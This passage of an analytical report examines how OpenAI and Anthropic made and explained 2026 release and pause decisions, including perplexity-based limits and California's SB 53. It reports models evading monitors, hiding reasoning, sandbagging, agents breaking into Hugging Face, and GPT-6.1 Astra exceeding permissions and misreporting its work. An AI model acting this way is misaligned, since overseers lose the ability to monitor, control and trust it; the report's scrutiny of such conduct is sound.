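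Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Model 2 was therefore an ordinary research model, not one the company withheld as too dangerous. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data, so Model 2 did a great deal of work inside the company without the scrutiny that comes with a launch.

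### GPT-6 Astra, released with restricted hacking abilities

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and advice from experts. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began to monitor the model whenever it worked as an agent, including during training.

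On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it had rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI reported that Astra had built an attack that broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer running it. Astra had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

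In four posts on Astra's safety between 7 August and 3 September, OpenAI did not mention the Safety Advisory Group or name anyone who had approved the release.

OpenAI gave some cybersecurity customers access to GPT-6 Astra first and other paying customers were due to follow, but users on the free and cheapest plans got no access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI initially limited the advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It had also launched Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6, as a limited preview before a broader release, although it rated that generation only High for cyberattacks.

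OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

#### How well the safeguards worked

OpenAI reported, as evidence of protection against malicious users, that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 83% of the time (1 − 0.915²⁰). OpenAI also protects against misuse with separate filters and checks on suspicious accounts.

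The evidence on Astra's own behaviour was mixed. In one set of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack decoy systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But on 28 September AISI published simulations in which Astra carried out cyberattacks on its own initiative more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026).

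Both results can be right. OpenAI had designed its decoy test around the Hugging Face break-in, and a model can learn to avoid the misconduct its developer is looking for while still committing other kinds. AISI had tested Astra before the release, but the findings came out more than three weeks after customers began using the model.

OpenAI also admitted a weakness in its monitoring, which relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform in tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI describes alignment as its main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an extra layer. Because monitoring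 was weaker for Astra, more depended on OpenAI being right about the model's alignment.

#### A different answer at Anthropic

Anthropic, by contrast, maintained on 14 August, a week after OpenAI's first warning about Astra, that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. The companies differed partly because only OpenAI's rules included a cyber threshold that imposed requirements during development.

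### OpenAI's pauses in training and tool use

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice in 2026, first after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July and again after an agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot on 20 September.

The two weeks usually given as the length of the first pause apply only to reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. Other parts of the pause lasted longer. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then restored this work one task at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August that many research tasks were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned training run.

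OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. It prioritized moving safety and alignment research to the new, more secure systems. This was sensible, because the pause would otherwise have delayed the research needed to end it.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and no longer let them use tools. It promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). It gave no date, and only OpenAI can judge whether it has met this condition. The company must have lifted at least part of the pause before it launched a new frontier model on 17 November, because it could not have tested that model otherwise.

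In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, staff who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this alert had that priority, they were about two hours late. OpenAI's newer 35-second stop mechanism helps only after somebody gives the order, and deciding to give it may well have caused most of the delay in September.

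### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved for its conduct

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. It cited the model's conduct, not a new dangerous ability. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave false accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

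OpenAI's capability thresholds would not have prevented this model's release. GPT-6 Astra was already rated Critical and on sale, so OpenAI could have given the new version the same rating and sold it with the same safeguards. But the argument for releasing a Critical model has to cover the model's own unauthorised actions, so bad conduct by the model undermines that argument.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, announced the decision in a statement but did not say who made it. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting on its work, but did not say what score would have met it, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

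The failure was related to a trait that makes a model more useful to customers. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. But the obstacle that a persistent model tries to get around may be a rule. For example, an agent that can't open a file might look for another copy of it or for someone else's password. OpenAI wanted to encourage the first kind of persistence without the second.

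Journalists disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled or postponed the model. Beaumont called it a delay, while ETV Bharat reported a cancellation. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI described it as a delay on 18 November. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* pointed out that the company did not disclose whether it would continue to test the model internally. This omission matters because most of the known incidents with OpenAI's agents happened during internal testing rather than customer use.

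OpenAI did sell GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model of the same generation, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* uses that model as a point of comparison. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving the larger GPT-6.1 model.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a very similar fault. Because the quoted findings compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra and not with GPT-6.1 Astra, they don't show whether OpenAI had reduced the fault to an acceptable level or had become more willing to accept it.

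GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. It was the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. thezvi credits the company with admitting this plainly but doubts that its safeguards would be enough if they were needed.

### The part of the RSP that Anthropic activated

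On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the second amendment to the prospectus for its share sale that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. OpenAI, by contrast, had published a long post when it rated Astra Critical.

In an earlier version of its prospectus, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened. In another, dated 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. Anthropic could also be late to notice the next acceleration, which may help explain why it based its November decision on forecasts.

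Meeting the threshold activated the RSP's plans for automated research, which do not include a halt. Besides logging critical development work, Anthropic intends to use AI to look for threats from insiders, among which it counts its own AI systems. It also aims to become better at finding jailbreaks in its products than all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic was still working out the implications when it disclosed that the threshold had been met.

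The decision attracted more attention a week later, when the Financial Times reported it on the eve of the share sale, according to the Swedish press report *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026). On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself. The signatories included the author Steven Pinker and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling investors that self-improving AI was the company's competitive advantage.

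Tegmark's complaint identifies a gap in the policy. Anthropic had declared that its research might be approaching a runaway process, and the measures that followed were mostly better records and monitoring. These could help staff notice a dangerous change, but they don't slow the process down.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of security and alignment before starting.

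Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others. It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests starting in November would have been risky for a company that expected determined thieves.

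Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it. That is a considerable sacrifice, though it doesn't immediately affect customers, who can still buy the existing models. The RSP did not clearly require the delay, so Anthropic went further than its written commitments.

The company will also try a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff may not use the model for research that would make future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive proposes that legislation include speed limits on AI that improves itself, and Mathur reports that he wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's waiting period is about a sixth to a quarter as long. Two weeks is probably enough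 for some extra tests, but not for one like the trial of novices in a laboratory, whose sessions alone took eight weeks.

### The staff warnings of November 2026

Some employees think measures like these are far from enough. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

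On 24 November Axios published a broader report, citing more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. Staff at both companies doubted that their employers could safely release the most capable models in internal use. Some thought the problems were solvable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. There was also debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

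The employees' main technical worries were that reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat for its rewards and get around restrictions, and that the most advanced models increasingly hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. In some tests, staff had found it difficult or impossible to control the models, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

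Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that some employees also feared executives would put profits ahead of safety and had become "out of touch" with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* connects Anthropic's reply with the company's delay in pre-training. As reported in the press, neither reply disputed that the models were hard to control.

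The report has limits as evidence. The employees were anonymous, two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff, and those who are worried have more reason to talk to a journalist than those who aren't. Outsiders also can't examine the unreleased models. But OpenAI's own documents support the claim about hidden reasoning, because the company had already published evidence of the same trend in the models it sells. Astra could evade the company's monitors in some tests in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better at it in November.

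Anthropic is right about internal models, and this weakens the case for keeping a dangerous model in-house as a compromise. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no customer involved. If a company worries that it can't control a model, refusing to release it solves only part of the problem.

### The decisions compared

| Case | Concern | Who decided or announced it | Outcome | Duration and sequel |
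|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Possible help for novices with biological weapons | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, according to the rules | General release with ASL-3 protections | Protections still in place, though filters were off for some traffic until April 2026 |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Too little testing of a model that OpenAI could not recall | Altman announced it | Delay | Less than a month |
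| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Amodei announced it | Limited release | About two months, then Fable 5 for the public |
| OpenAI's first pause, summer 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI, without naming anyone | Pause in training and some tool use | Two weeks for the latest models, until 28 August for the largest run |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Critical cyber capability | OpenAI, without naming anyone | Delay, then release with restricted hacking functions | 27 days from the warning to the release |
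| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Agents exceeding their limits | OpenAI, without naming anyone | Pause in training, evaluation and tool use | No end date given |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Exceeding its scope and misreporting its work | The head of safety systems announced it | No release | GPT-6.2 Astra followed after 50 days |
| Anthropic's research threshold, November 2026 | Accelerating AI research | Anthropic, in its share prospectus | More internal controls, without a halt | Continuing |
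| Anthropic's next training run, November 2026 | Security and alignment not yet good enough | Amodei announced it | Delay | At least six weeks, to January |

Seven of these nine decisions ended in restriction or delay. Only one kept a finished model from customers altogether, and OpenAI was selling a successor less than two months later. The research threshold led to more internal controls but no halt. The delays and limited releases whose length is known usually lasted between two weeks and two months.

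Capability thresholds directly affected three of the nine decisions, those on Opus 4, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's research. In practice, the thresholds determined what protections a company needed before it could sell a model, and they kept neither Opus 4 nor GPT-6 Astra off the market. The one model that OpenAI shelved failed because of how it behaved, and the company has no published threshold for behavior.

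The list leaves out releases that had no special restrictions and can't include models that a company dropped quietly, so it doesn't show how often the companies hold back. A low rate of refusal also doesn't prove recklessness, since restricting a model can be enough to make it acceptably safe. A company would face a harder test if no available safeguard could make its model safe enough and a competitor was about to release an equally capable one. It would then have to withhold the model for as long as the problem lasted and lose customers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did that in any of these cases.

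## How scientific leaders explain these decisions to the public

Few people read system cards or Risk Reports. Most hear about release decisions from interviews and essays, and Jared Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki have given some of the fullest such accounts. Both explained clearly why their companies were worried but said much less about why going ahead was still acceptable.

### Kaplan on a danger nobody had established

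When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Kaplan told TIME that the company was "not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". But he thought the model was close enough to dangerous that Anthropic couldn't rule out the risk, so he wanted to "bias towards caution". The fear was that a novice like Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, could use the model to make a far more destructive weapon than he could without it.

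This reasoning depends on the size of the possible harm. Kaplan pointed out that most things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID killed millions. If, to use invented figures, an unprotected model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people, the expected number of deaths would be 100, the same as for an attack that was certain to kill 100 people. Safeguards can therefore be worthwhile even if they will very probably prove unnecessary.

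The same arithmetic applies to the risk that remains after the company adds safeguards. If the safeguards prevent 90% of such attacks, the expected number of deaths is still 10. Kaplan admitted that the protections weren't perfect and that a single attacker who got through could cause enormous harm. He explained why uncertainty justified the safeguards, but he didn't explain why the remaining uncertainty was acceptable or how much would have stopped the company from releasing Opus 4.

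Kaplan's account of the evidence was also more alarming than the evidence. He said Anthropic's modelling suggested that someone might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and he described the model's performance in trials as "significantly greater" than that of Google search or earlier models. But those trials tested only written plans, and every participant made at least one critical mistake. An interview can't cover a whole system card, and the journalist chooses the quotations, but it would have taken only one sentence to mention the mistakes.

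TIME introduced Kaplan as Anthropic's chief scientist but didn't mention that he was also its Responsible Scaling Officer. Readers would have thought he was an expert interpreting a result, although the rules made him one of the two people responsible for the decision.

### Kaplan on promises that bind only one company

In February 2026 Kaplan spoke to TIME again to defend the version of the RSP that withdrew Anthropic's pledge to pause. He argued against unilateral commitments, promises that a company keeps regardless of what its competitors do.

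Nine months earlier, Kaplan had defended such restraint by saying that if Anthropic showed it could constrain itself without losing money, the wider industry might adopt safer practices. Anthropic also argued that the policy gave it a commercial reason to finish its safeguards on time, because otherwise it would have to hold back new models and lose customers. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan told TIME while the company was preparing the protections for Opus 4.

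The commercial argument works only if the company will stop when its safeguards are late. Without the pledge, Anthropic may still finish its safeguards on time out of conviction or fear of a scandal, but missing the deadline no longer automatically blocks a launch. The argument about influence is also somewhat weaker, because a company that restrains itself only when its competitors do doesn't set much of an example.

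Kaplan could reasonably have changed his mind for the reasons Anthropic gave when it announced the new policy. One reason was that a single company might be unable to achieve the strongest protections. This was a change from May 2025, when Anthropic still aimed to have defences that would deter state hackers by the time it needed the next safety level.

TIME reported in 2025 that critics worried companies would abandon voluntary policies when they mattered most. Anthropic alone judged whether it was complying, and the only outside penalty for a breach was damage to its reputation. The February change partly proved these critics right. Anthropic replies that if the most careful developer pauses, the least careful ones set the pace, and that its new Risk Reports give outsiders more to examine. The reports have helped, because METR could not have disputed Anthropic's reading of the research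 threshold without one.

The argument about pace depends on the assumption that Anthropic needs to stay at the front to have any influence. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei concedes a company can do this from second place. Anthropic could therefore lose some of its lead and keep its influence, though probably not if it fell years behind.

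### Pachocki's call for a slowdown

On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist called for "extreme caution" in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He also wanted frameworks like the RSP to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce them.

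He had taken a milder position in July, when he, Amodei and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed a statement with more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

The most informative part of Pachocki's essay concerns a safeguard that is getting weaker: reading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI rewards a model for the result of its reasoning but tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. Pachocki gave several reasons why this works less well than it did:

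- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line it is trying to keep.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pre-training lets models solve harder problems without writing down any reasoning at all.

He also acknowledged that models unevenly apply what they have learned. During the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of their training in other ways.

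OpenAI had just judged Astra safe enough to release, but Pachocki didn't explain why that was acceptable when monitoring was deteriorating. He described Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but didn't mention Astra's Critical rating. He based his "strong expectation" that AI could soon drive its own improvement on "internal results" that he didn't describe. He also put no figure on "maximum speed" or "much longer", so nobody can tell when OpenAI would be going too fast by his standard.

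OpenAI published a second post the same day, reporting that its researchers got 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* and Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* both reported this alongside Pachocki's warning. Pachocki addressed this awkward contrast, writing that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improving AI because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, but that this didn't make rapid acceleration the right choice for the field as a whole.

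Kaplan argues against unilateral promises because of the same problem of competition. Pachocki, however, wrote that OpenAI would also "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He named no condition in advance, but OpenAI paused training of its most capable models less than three weeks later, so his statement had some substance.

Pachocki's best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly was that powerful, aligned AI could secure critical computer systems and protect people against other AI agents. This is a good reason to give defenders early access to existing models, but it justifies faster training only if attackers would otherwise get better models first. Pachocki gave no estimate of how likely that was. He did warn against using defence as an excuse for recklessness.

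### Perplexity as a limit on development

In November, Pachocki (2026) made a more concrete proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published OpenAI's internal scores on a measure of how well its models predict text, and suggested that developers use this measure to set common limits. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

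A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate perplexity, testers take the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Log-perplexity is also known as cross-entropy loss, or simply loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Lower is better for both.

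Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4 to the correct tokens in a four-token text. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92, which add up to 3.22. Dividing by four gives a log-perplexity of 0.80 and a perplexity of about 2.2, so the model's average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. If a better model raises the second probability from 0.25 to 0.4, the log-perplexity falls to 0.69.

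Pachocki is worried about a similar small change. The scores below come from his essay, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts each score into the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
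|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of written reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but OpenAI expects major new abilities |

Kaplan and his colleagues showed in 2020 that developers can predict loss fairly well from a model's size, data and computing power. This gives a limit based on loss an advantage over a capability threshold, because a company could estimate before a large training run whether the model would cross the limit. OpenAI, by contrast, discovered that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities only after it had built the model.

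But nobody knows beforehand which abilities a given score will bring. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki does not know what to expect at 0.68 either. This is a reason to stop there and look, but it also makes the exact limit somewhat arbitrary.

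#### Comparing scores

Companies can't directly compare their scores, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67, and only the second model appears to have passed Pachocki's danger zone.

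Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but the companies would still need to test on the same text. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), and OpenAI is very unlikely to share that code with competitors. An independent body could keep a secret test set, which would also stop companies from training on it.

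Pachocki acknowledged the difficulty of comparison, along with several other weaknesses that Mint's *Explained* quotes. One is that some text is unpredictable, so loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the lowest possible loss were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove about an eighth of the avoidable loss, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Progress could therefore look slower on the graph just as it was becoming more important.

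Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. He also did not say who would verify the scores or how anyone would measure the monitoring milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). A company can therefore endorse the proposal without committing to anything.

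#### Kaplan's reply

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own scores. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, suspected that METR had already seen them privately. On 4 December, twelve days after Pachocki's essay, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He explained why he considered loss a good research tool but a flawed basis for a limit.

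His main objection is that loss measures only pre-training. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese press report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
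| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Mowshowitz noticed something similar in OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same score. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning.

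Kaplan also warned that a limit on pre-training could make companies rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's larger models have recently scored better on its automated tests for misalignment, where lower is better, with scores ranging from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A limit on pre-training might therefore favour smaller, less aligned models. But Kaplan acknowledged that these scores are harder to interpret because models are getting better at recognising tests.

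He would instead combine several measures, including general capability scores, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, and auditors inside the companies. He also favours a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to develop the next one.

Kaplan's figures are a convincing argument against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". He had already conceded that written reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its loss. The two largely agree about the goal but differ about how much weight to give loss. Their exchange also gave outsiders data that both companies had kept secret for years.

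### Jain on GPT-6.1 Astra, and who speaks when

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model exceeded its permissions and misreported its work, problems that neither loss nor a capability index would have identified. According to CBS News, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a "trade off" between obeying limits and persisting with hard tasks, and an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment before a release.

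Jain's statement identifies the model's faults, which makes it more useful than Pachocki's September essay for understanding why a particular product didn't appear. But it is much less useful for judging the decision, because Jain gave neither test results nor the standard the model had to meet.

The choice of speaker seems to depend on the kind of news. Chief executives announced changes that affected strategy or a prominent launch. Altman announced the delay to OpenAI's open-weight model, and Amodei announced the restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview and the postponement of an Anthropic training run. Kaplan and Pachocki discussed ambiguous evidence, company policy and the direction of the field. A safety lead explained why a specific model had failed. This is only a rough pattern because there are so few cases, and OpenAI named nobody when it approved GPT-6 Astra.

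The arrangement makes sense for explaining technical matters, but it can hide who is responsible. Jain may have been announcing a decision that was formally Altman's. If so, journalists were questioning the person who understood the tests, but they also needed to question the person who had weighed the results against the loss of a flagship product.

### Whether warnings advertise the product

Many people suspect that companies exaggerate the dangers of their models because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. Mint raised this possibility about Mythos Preview. Kaplan warned about Opus 4 on the day it went on sale as a competitor to ChatGPT. Warnings about AI that improves itself may also appeal to investors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* describes investors rushing to fund that kind of research, with $650 million going to one start-up,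 Recursive Superintelligence.

Other people deny the danger. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, dismissed warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives", and the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said they were "becoming a panic". Huang has a large financial interest in rejecting the warnings because his company sells the chips that AI developers need, but neither side's interests show whether its claims are true.

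It is more useful to ask what a company gave up when it issued a warning. Publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores gave competitors a clearer view of its progress, as Pachocki acknowledged at the time. OpenAI also suspended training and gave up a planned flagship release, and Anthropic postponed a training run. An ordinary advertising campaign would not require these sacrifices. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview is weaker evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic planned to charge the participants eventually.

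Amodei claims a longer record of such sacrifices, though Mowshowitz doubts that all of them were voluntary. To judge, outsiders would need to know what the company expected to lose each time and what alternatives it had.

The content of a warning also helps show whether it is advertising. Claiming that a model can find flaws in every major browser both frightens people and attracts customers. Saying that a model misreports its own work mostly drives customers away, as does Pachocki's admission that OpenAI is losing a way to monitor its models, so these warnings are hard to explain as advertising.

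A warning can be sincere and still help sales. Kaplan may have been worried about Opus 4 while knowing that the publicity would not hurt Anthropic. People who suspect that a warning is advertising therefore have good reason to ask for evidence that outsiders can check, but not to ignore the warning.

### What a good explanation would contain

To judge a release decision, an outsider needs to know what the company found, how sure it was, who decided, who disagreed, and what would change the decision. The table compares two of the public explanations on these points.

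| Element | Kaplan on Claude Opus 4 | Jain on GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | More help to novices than search engines or earlier models gave, without figures | Exceeded its scope and reported poorly on its work, without figures |
| Uncertainty | Stated clearly | Not discussed |
| Decision-maker | Not identified, although Kaplan was one under the rules | Not identified |
| Dissent | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
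| Condition for reversal | Weaker protections if further tests showed that the stronger ones were unnecessary | None beyond meeting an unspecified bar |

Dissent is the most sensitive of these. Advisers may speak less freely if they expect the press to report their objections, and an executive may avoid asking for advice that could embarrass the company later. A company can reduce both problems by publishing the objection and the number of people who shared it, without naming them. If nobody objected, it can say so, which would be useful to know about a difficult case.

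When a company says what would reverse its decision, it should name something an outsider could check. OpenAI promised in September to resume training once it was "confident" in additional safeguards, but outsiders can't check its confidence. A test score, an outside assessor's finding or a review date would be better.

OpenAI could have published a statement like the following about GPT-6.1 Astra, with real figures replacing these invented ones. The model exceeded its permissions in 4% of 2,000 long tasks, above the company's limit of 1%. The true rate might be higher, because the model appeared to recognise some of the tests. The chief executive accepted the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation not to release it, although two members would have allowed a limited release. OpenAI would reconsider if an outside assessor measured a rate below 1%. Such a statement would have revealed little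 to competitors or attackers, and readers could have used it to check whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale seven weeks later, met the same limit.

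## What governments are told and what they can enforce

A company that broke its own safety framework used to risk only its reputation. Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue it for a penalty. New York and Illinois will have similar laws from January 2027. None of these laws lets a state stop a release. The European Union can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but it doesn't approve models in advance.

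### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and most of its duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's thresholds and protections, its use of outside testers, and how it reviews the evidence before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The state doesn't set the thresholds. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalize what it and many other companies already did.

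The company must then report on its decisions:

- By the day of release, it publishes a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It can include these in a system card.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
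- Within 30 days of a material change to its framework, it publishes the new text and a justification.
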